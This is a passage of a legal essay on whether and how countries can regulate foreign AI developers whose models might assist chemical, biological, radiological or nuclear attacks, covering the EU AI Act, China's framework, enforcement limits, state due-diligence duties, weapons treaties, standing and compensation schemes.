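Under universal jurisdiction, any country may try certain criminals, such as pirates, wherever they acted and whoever they hurt. For CBRN attacks, the closest equivalent is a 1997 United Nations treaty on terrorist bombings. It covers devices that release toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation, and its members must try or extradite suspects they find on their territory. People who help with an attack are guilty only if they do so intentionally, which excludes a developer that was only careless.

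### Whether a risk counts as an effect

In the third situation, D's best argument is that the danger is itself an effect. The case law gives this argument limited support. *Hartford Fire* involved harm that, according to the complaint, had already happened. The *Restatement (Third)* also covers conduct that "is intended to have" a substantial effect, but a careless developer does not intend an epidemic, and the later version dropped the reference to intent from its main rule.

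*Intel* is more helpful because the judges accepted probable effects. But an attack can be improbable and still be worth considerable effort to prevent. The expert survey's median estimate, a 0.3 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, implies 300 expected deaths a year. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population could expect about three of them if the deaths were spread evenly. The estimate covers every possible cause, so any one developer's share would be smaller. A court could decide that a small chance of an enormous loss is a substantial effect, but none appears to have done so.

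D already spends money on vaccines and disease monitoring because of the risk, but this doesn't give it authority over the foreign developer, since D chooses how much to spend. If such spending were enough, a government could gain authority over any foreign company by preparing for something the company might do.

The more general problem is that if a possible epidemic were enough, nearly every country could make the same claim. About 200 governments could each regulate every frontier developer, and requiring a genuine connection would exclude almost none of them. The vitamin makers also had to answer to several governments, but only after they had overcharged people in each place. It seems better to say that D has a real interest in how the developer behaves but probably lacks authority over a developer with no other link to D until an attack happens or is clearly likely.

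### The European Union's rules for foreign developers

The EU avoids most of this difficulty by regulating access to its market. Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to a legal guide on JD Supra, this includes supplying a model free of charge as part of a commercial activity. The Act would therefore probably cover a company that releases open weights to attract business customers, but it might not cover a hobbyist who posts a model for fun.

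A developer can try to avoid the EU's AI Act by excluding Europeans in its licence. Meta did this in 2025 with Llama 4, whose licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Such a term may matter a good deal in deciding who has duties under the act, but it is unlikely to stop a terrorist in the EU from downloading the model.

Article 2 also covers foreign companies whose AI *systems* produce output that somebody uses in the EU. Read literally, this might include a chatbot that gave a man in Brazil instructions he then followed in Paris. But the act's introduction refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, and the duties on CBRN risk apply to models on the EU market, not to output. The act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. A foreign developer that used a dangerous model only inside the company would therefore have no duties under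 the act, even if somebody later used its stolen weights to attack Europe.

The act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or society. So a developer can face stricter duties because of a harm that has not happened, but the EU's authority over the developer comes from the sale or release in Europe. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the act's computing threshold may miss models that gain their abilities from reasoning at length when people use them. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

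A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is not acceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is. The CBRN assessment covers whether a model would make it much easier for someone to obtain or use a weapon, or make an attack much worse, and the code sets no condition on where the attack would happen.

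The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says developers will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they should go through the process before major decisions such as a release or a large training run. An American company that follows the code therefore accepts European expectations about work it does in California.

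Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must find another way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

### China's framework

The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a national standards committee in 2024 and updated in 2025, also warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It does not list radiological weapons separately. The 2024 version advises developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data, which is more intrusive than anything in the California or New York laws. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

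China's binding rules are narrower. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks these rules. The measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, but they do not require a test of how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Caputo noted in January 2025 that a broader AI law had been circulating in draft since 2023.

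China and the EU both base their binding rules for foreign developers on what those developers supply in China or the EU. Neither claims authority over a developer just because its model might help someone carry out an attack there.

### What a country can enforce

The *Lotus* judges gave countries wide freedom to make rules but almost none to enforce them abroad. A country "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without permission. Turkey was able to try Lieutenant Demons because his ship had docked in Constantinople. If the ship had sailed straight home, the Turkish police could not have arrested him in France.

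EU inspectors cannot search a developer's office in San Francisco or Hangzhou unless the American or Chinese government agrees. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Officials can ask the representative for documents, but the representative may know little about what happens in the developer's laboratory.

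Fines work if the company has assets that the regulator can reach. The European Commission's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. The Commission could collect the money from the company's European offices and bank accounts. If the company had neither, the Commission would need help from foreign courts, and American courts generally refuse to collect foreign governments' fines.

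A country's strongest threat is usually to close its market, so its bargaining power depends on how much that market is worth to the developer, not on how much danger the country faces. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $3 billion a year in the EU, including $40 million in Denmark, and a safety rule would cost it $500 million a year. If the EU imposes the rule, the developer will comply, because leaving would cost it six times as much. If Denmark alone imposes the rule, the developer will leave Denmark, which, like Vermont in the earlier example, will lose the service and gain almost no safety.

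Rules in a large market can also protect people outside it. The law firm Slaughter and May considers whether the AI Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules everywhere because that is simpler than running two systems. This is most likely for safeguards built into a model during training, since a company will rarely train a second frontier model without them, but it can more easily switch off filters for users outside Europe.

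Blocking a service gives only partial protection. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about a month. Demand rose for VPNs, which let people appear to be in another country. A determined attacker could use a VPN or travel abroad. A ban on an open-weight model would be even weaker, because it cannot remove copies people have already saved. Bans and fines are also of little use against a developer with no customers, staff or money in the country, and the country's legal authority is weakest in that case too.

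### Overlapping claims

If several countries are allowed to regulate the same developer, their rules may conflict. The EU might demand detailed test results that American export controls forbid the company to share. Governments sometimes make such conflicts worse on purpose. The EU, for example, has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so a company that trades with those countries can break one law by obeying the other.

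Lawyers often answer this objection with *comity*, the respect that one country's courts and legislators show for another's laws, but they disagree about how much respect it requires. The majority in *Hartford Fire* saw no "true conflict", because British law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. The same reasoning would often let the most cautious government set the rules for AI. If the EU required three months of testing and the United States required none, a developer could obey both by testing for three months.

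Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, wanted to weigh each country's connection and interest to decide whether applying American law was reasonable. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* points out that he quoted the parts of the test that favoured Britain and left out parts that favoured the United States, including the effects there. His selective quotation illustrates how much such a test leaves to the judge. Britain supported a balancing test in its brief to the Court, while Canada argued that when laws conflict, the law of the place where the conduct happened should always prevail. Canada's rule would be clear, but for AI it would leave exposed countries dependent on the law of whichever country hosted the developer.

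In 2004 the US Supreme Court called case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable". The *Restatement (Fourth)* treats reasonableness only as a way of interpreting American statutes, and in 1988 the EU's court refused to let comity limit the EU's competition rules. Ryngaert agrees that international custom does not require balancing, but he thinks that general principles, such as proportionality and not interfering in other countries' affairs, still give reasonableness some legal force.

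By that standard, D could more easily defend requiring developers to publish safety tests than imposing a rule that delayed a model's release worldwide, even if its market were large enough to impose either. The same is true of an American state. Governments could avoid some conflicts by accepting each other's safety tests, as California has offered to accept a federal reporting standard. That would work best between governments that already trust each other's regulators.

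## What countries owe one another, and which of them may complain

If country D has no authority over a developer in country A, it can still complain that A's government should have controlled the developer. D would have to show that A owed D a duty and broke it. Several duties in international law might fit, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, damaged crops and trees in Washington state. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it held that no country may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another, if the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". There were few international precedents, so the tribunal relied partly on disputes between American states, including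 Missouri's suit over sewage and Georgia's over fumes from copper smelting.

The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 extended the idea to acts by unknown people. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The court said a country must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other countries' rights.

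In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court said that a country must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant environmental damage to another, which includes supervising private companies. Argentina could not prove that the one working mill had polluted the river. But Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to inform a joint river commission before it authorised the mills, and Argentina won on that point without having to prove harm. The only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken this duty, and the mill stayed open.

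The court's most direct statement about failing to regulate companies came in its unanimous climate opinion of July 2025. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a country may be responsible if it fails to take due care to limit private emissions by law. The opinion is advisory, so it isn't binding. It also concerns the environment, and an epidemic among people is a different kind of harm, although the Trail tribunal also mentioned injury to persons.

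### How much care a country must take

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) give the most detailed account of the duty. The commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law. Its articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm abroad and those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", a description that suits a deadly epidemic well.

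A country owes *due diligence*, which the commission describes as the care expected of a good government. It does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. More dangerous activities require more care, and rich countries with capable officials must do more than poor ones. A government must also keep up with science and look for activities that might be dangerous, so A could not excuse itself by never asking what its developers' models can do.

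When a private company runs the activity, the government's job is to set suitable rules and enforce them. The commission cites a 1986 accident at the Swiss company Sandoz that polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough.

By this standard, state laws could help the United States. International law treats the conduct of a federation's states as the conduct of the whole country, so American lawyers could cite California's SB 53 as evidence of due diligence. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, those lawyers would have less to cite.

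SB 53 would still fall short of the articles if they applied in full, because they require a government to authorise a hazardous activity before it begins. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all let a developer train and release a model without permission. However, governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, so the articles bind a country only where they reflect *custom*, the unwritten law that countries create by what they do and accept as law. The general duty to prevent serious harm is custom, but it is much less clear that custom requires a licence for every hazardous activity.

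Scientific uncertainty does not necessarily excuse a country from acting. The commission says that due diligence can involve acting "by way of abundant caution" before the evidence is complete. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that this precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges countries to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

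The argument is about extinction, but much of it would apply to a deadly epidemic, for which the evidence is also incomplete. One objection is that governments still disagree about whether precaution is a binding principle or only a sensible policy. Another is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a country's own jurisdiction. It is therefore doubtful that A has a duty to protect the lives of people in D, though D clearly does. The argument may better support the claim that D has its own reason to regulate than the claim that A owes D anything.

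### Whether releasing a model counts

The commission limited its articles to harm that arises from an activity's "physical consequences". In its example, the articles cover the risk that stockpiled weapons will explode by accident, which comes from their physical nature, but not the risk that somebody will use them in a war, because stockpiling weapons does not by itself lead to their use.

An AI model resembles the second risk, because a file of numbers cannot by itself make people in another country ill. Somebody has to read the model's answers, grow the virus and decide to release the virus. The articles therefore probably do not cover the release of a model, even though their definition of risk fits an epidemic.

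The customary duties behind the articles may be wider. In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that countries owe due diligence over AI under two separate principles. The *Corfu Channel* principle requires a country to act if it knows or should know that somebody on its territory is violating another country's rights. The *no-harm* principle requires care whenever there is a risk, even if the activity is lawful. In response to the commission's limit to physical consequences, they point out that countries have sometimes recognised losses such as anxiety over possible nuclear damage.

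That reply does not quite deal with the difficulty here, because deaths in an epidemic would be physical harm by anyone's definition. The difficulty is that a criminal's act comes between the developer and the deaths. In most of Coco and Dias's examples, either a system fails or someone uses it from within the careless country. In the opening example, the developer is in A but the man who misuses the model is in B.

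International courts have held countries responsible even when a third party did the harm. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to destroy dozens of merchant ships. An American diplomat had warned the British government before the ship sailed. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence, and ordered it to pay $15.5 million for this and related failures. Britain had argued partly that its domestic law limited what it could do, but the tribunal answered that a country must amend its laws when they are insufficient.

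In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. Serbia had influence over the people responsible and knew of the serious risk, though it had not ordered the killings.

These governments knew much more than A would usually know. Britain had heard about a particular ship and Serbia about a particular army, while A might know only that a model gives good answers about viruses and that millions of people use it. Both disputes also involved special duties. A treaty set the standard for neutral countries in the *Alabama* case, and in Serbia's case the Genocide Convention required states to prevent genocide.

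A's duty would be much clearer if a developer told A's government that a named customer seemed to be making a weapon. A would then have to take reasonable steps to stop him, such as warning B. A's duty is uncertain when the danger is a general one that a released model poses to everyone. The best argument for a duty in that case is that a government that knows its companies are supplying something dangerous to strangers should at least find out how dangerous it is.

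### The duties in the weapons treaties

Several agreements require countries to control private people as well as their own armies. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, while the three treaties bind only the countries that have joined them.

| Agreement | Duty to control private actors | Words that might cover AI assistance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
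| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "Prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on the country's territory or under its jurisdiction or control | "Any necessary measures" | Concerns making or having a weapon, and does not mention assistance |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids countries to do | The ban on helping "in any way, anyone" | Probably requires knowledge |
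| Resolution 1540 | Outlaw work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and control related materials | "Assist"; "technology" | The technology must fall under an existing treaty, arrangement or national control list |
| Nuclear terrorism convention, Article 7 | Stop preparations on the country's territory for attacks anywhere | "Technical assistance or information" | The helper must act "knowingly" |

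The Biological Weapons Convention places a duty most clearly on B, where the man grows his virus. B must prevent this, and restricting dangerous models inside B might be one of the "necessary measures". This duty is harder to apply to A, because the developer under A's jurisdiction is not developing a biological weapon. The convention also bans equipment "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, but that does not describe a general-purpose model. Even a model trained to design pathogens would not itself use them.

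Another article of the same convention forbids a country to assist others in making biological weapons, but it names only countries, groups of countries and international organisations as recipients, which leaves out a lone attacker. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids assistance to "anyone", even though chemical weapons spread less than biological ones. Resolution 1540 partly closes this gap by requiring countries to outlaw assistance with biological weapons too.

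A developer does not knowingly help a terrorist just because its filters occasionally fail, though it might if it watched a customer plan a sarin attack and kept answering his questions. The rules on assistance are therefore mostly about criminal accomplices. They do not obviously require a government to make developers test their models for dangers nobody has yet noticed.

The word "technology" in Resolution 1540 may be more useful, because a country can decide what goes on its own control list. While model weights are on such a list, the resolution gives a country some duty to control them if they could be used to design a weapon. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export controls, but the rule exempted open-weight models, and in May the United States announced that it would withdraw the rule.

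Radiological weapons appear only in the last row. Resolution 1540 does not mention them, while the nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 covers any device that spreads radioactive material if someone intends it to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention was built to address deliberate misuse by governments and poorly suits a world of private laboratories and start-ups. The criticism is only partly fair, because Article IV does deal with private people, but the convention has no inspectorate to check whether countries carry out that article. Sayapin wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to manage risk, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems before anything goes wrong.

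### Who may complain

If A has broken one of these duties, a second set of articles by the International Law Commission sets out who may complain. The UN General Assembly commended these articles to governments in 2001 without making them a treaty. Courts often treat them as a good statement of customary international law.

Under Article 42 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a country is *injured* if another country breaches a duty owed to it individually. It is also injured if another country breaches a duty owed to a group of countries or to the whole world, and the breach "specially affects" it. An injured country can demand that the other country stop, and can claim compensation for itself.

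Article 48 lets other countries complain when the duty protects an interest they share. They can demand that the country that breached it stop and promise not to do it again. They can also ask that country to compensate the victims, but they cannot claim reparations for themselves, as Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* notes.

*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) shows how little connection a country needs in order to complain in this second way. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, had lived in Senegal since 1990, and many people accused his government of torture. Senegal neither prosecuted him nor sent him to Belgium for trial. Belgium sued under the UN convention against torture, although none of the alleged victims in the Belgian case had been Belgian at the time of the alleged torture. The International Court of Justice held that every party to the convention had a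 common interest in seeing the others obey it, so Belgium did not have to show a special interest. The court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré or extradite him.

The weapons treaties also protect a common interest, so the same reasoning should let any party complain if A ignores its duties under them. A country in Vermont's position, with no AI industry and no more exposure than any other, could bring the complaint.

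### When everyone is injured

Compensation would be harder to settle if an epidemic reached every country. Under the commission's commentary on Article 42, a breach specially affects a country only if it sets that country apart from the others to which A owed the duty. This test is close to the "greater interest" in the discussion of American states. An epidemic that did equal damage everywhere would set no country apart, so no country would be injured under that part of the article, and A would owe each country less because it had hurt all of them.

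The solution is to treat A's duty as one it owes to each country separately. The Trail tribunal seems to have seen it this way. It asked whether the fumes had harmed the United States, and the American claim would have been just as strong if the fumes had also killed trees in a third country. Article 46 supports this reading because it lets each country make its own claim when a single wrongful act injures several. D's claim would then rest on the deaths in D, and deaths elsewhere would not weaken it.

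Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the court's climate opinion described the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as one that each country owes to the international community as a whole. But a country can owe a duty both to that community and to each country that suffers harm. Any country can then complain about harm to others, because the duty is owed to all, and a country that suffers harm can claim for its own losses, because the duty is also owed to it individually. This seems the most sensible view for an epidemic, though no court has ruled on it.

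Disarmament treaties may offer another basis for complaint. Article 42 also treats every party as injured when a breach "radically" changes the position of all the others. If A secretly built biological weapons, other countries might reasonably reconsider their own promises not to build them, but A's failure to supervise an AI company would hardly have that effect.

The rules also differ in when a country breaches them. Coco and Dias think A breaches the *Corfu Channel* principle only once somebody commits the wrongful act, and the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and A has failed to compensate for it. On that view, D could not complain under either principle before an attack. But if A fails to pass a law that a treaty requires, it is in breach as soon as the law is due. The treaties therefore give D its best complaint before an attack, though they cover careless developers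 the least.

A country with a right to complain may have no court that can hear its complaint. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both countries have consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction, and both opted out of the nuclear terrorism convention's clause on disputes. The Biological Weapons Convention lets any party complain to the Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there. An injured country may also suspend some of its own obligations to the country responsible, within limits, but small countries can exert little pressure this way.

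### Causation and compensation

To receive compensation, D would have to meet the climate opinion's standard of a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between A's breach and the deaths. The court said this standard was flexible enough for climate change. But greenhouse gases from many countries all contribute to the same warming, while an AI model may have contributed nothing to a particular attack.

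The 2025 laboratory trial estimated that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to prove that an attack succeeded because of a model. If 10 people would succeed without the model, 14 would succeed with it, so the model would account for 4 of the 14 successes, or 29 per cent. A judge who knew only that a successful attacker had used a model should then think the attacker would probably have succeeded without it. The model would have to more than double the chance of success to be the more likely explanation. Records of what the attacker asked could change the answer, but with an open-weight model there might be none.

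D would also have to show that the government's failure led to the model's help, since the developer might have released the same model even if A had required safety tests. Similarly, Serbia did not have to pay compensation because the court was not sure that Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty. A country can therefore breach its duty and owe only an admission that it did so.

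Because proof is so difficult, Tran looks at systems that compensate people regardless of fault. International agreements on nuclear accidents make a reactor's operator liable even if it was not at fault, and send all claims to one place. The operator is liable for accidents that terrorists cause, but not for those directly due to war. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the operator's country at least another €500 million, and the member countries together at least another €300 million. During the COVID-19 pandemic, no-fault schemes also paid people injured by vaccines, including in countries with weak courts.

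Tran is cautious about copying these systems. Taxpayers might have to pay for private companies' mistakes, and rival governments may not agree on who should contribute. It is also unclear who would be liable in place of the reactor operator. A small company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could not pay for a disaster, and that developer may not know what the company did.

The compensation may also be too small. The three layers add up to €1.5 billion, or €15,000 for each death in an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Nobody could collect even that without a way to decide which epidemics count, because no-fault liability removes the need to prove carelessness but still requires a link with the model. This kind of scheme may work better for a chemical attack, which has fewer victims and usually leaves police with a suspect to investigate.

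### Proposals for international action

Many proposals would avoid arguments about states' existing duties by creating new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an international agency that would check how well each country regulates frontier developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites. National regulators would assess risks before large training runs, which might eventually require their approval. The agency could grow out of the government AI safety institutes that already test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

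Belfield proposes to address the problem of consent by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Under a companion treaty, a country could import them only if the agency had certified its rules. Some steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that wanted the chips would therefore have a strong reason to accept inspections.

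The plan depends on frontier models still needing enormous computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. It would do little about small models that design viruses or open-weight models that people have already copied. It also gives great power to the few countries that control the chips, and they may prefer to use it for their own advantage. Country D would gain a regulator that could inspect A, but only if A joined.

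Official talks have been less ambitious. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, whose first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military uses. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and named engineered pandemics among the dangers.

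In the same month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The system would be used to find people who break the treaty, but it would not settle whether the treaty obliges a country to control what its own AI companies release.
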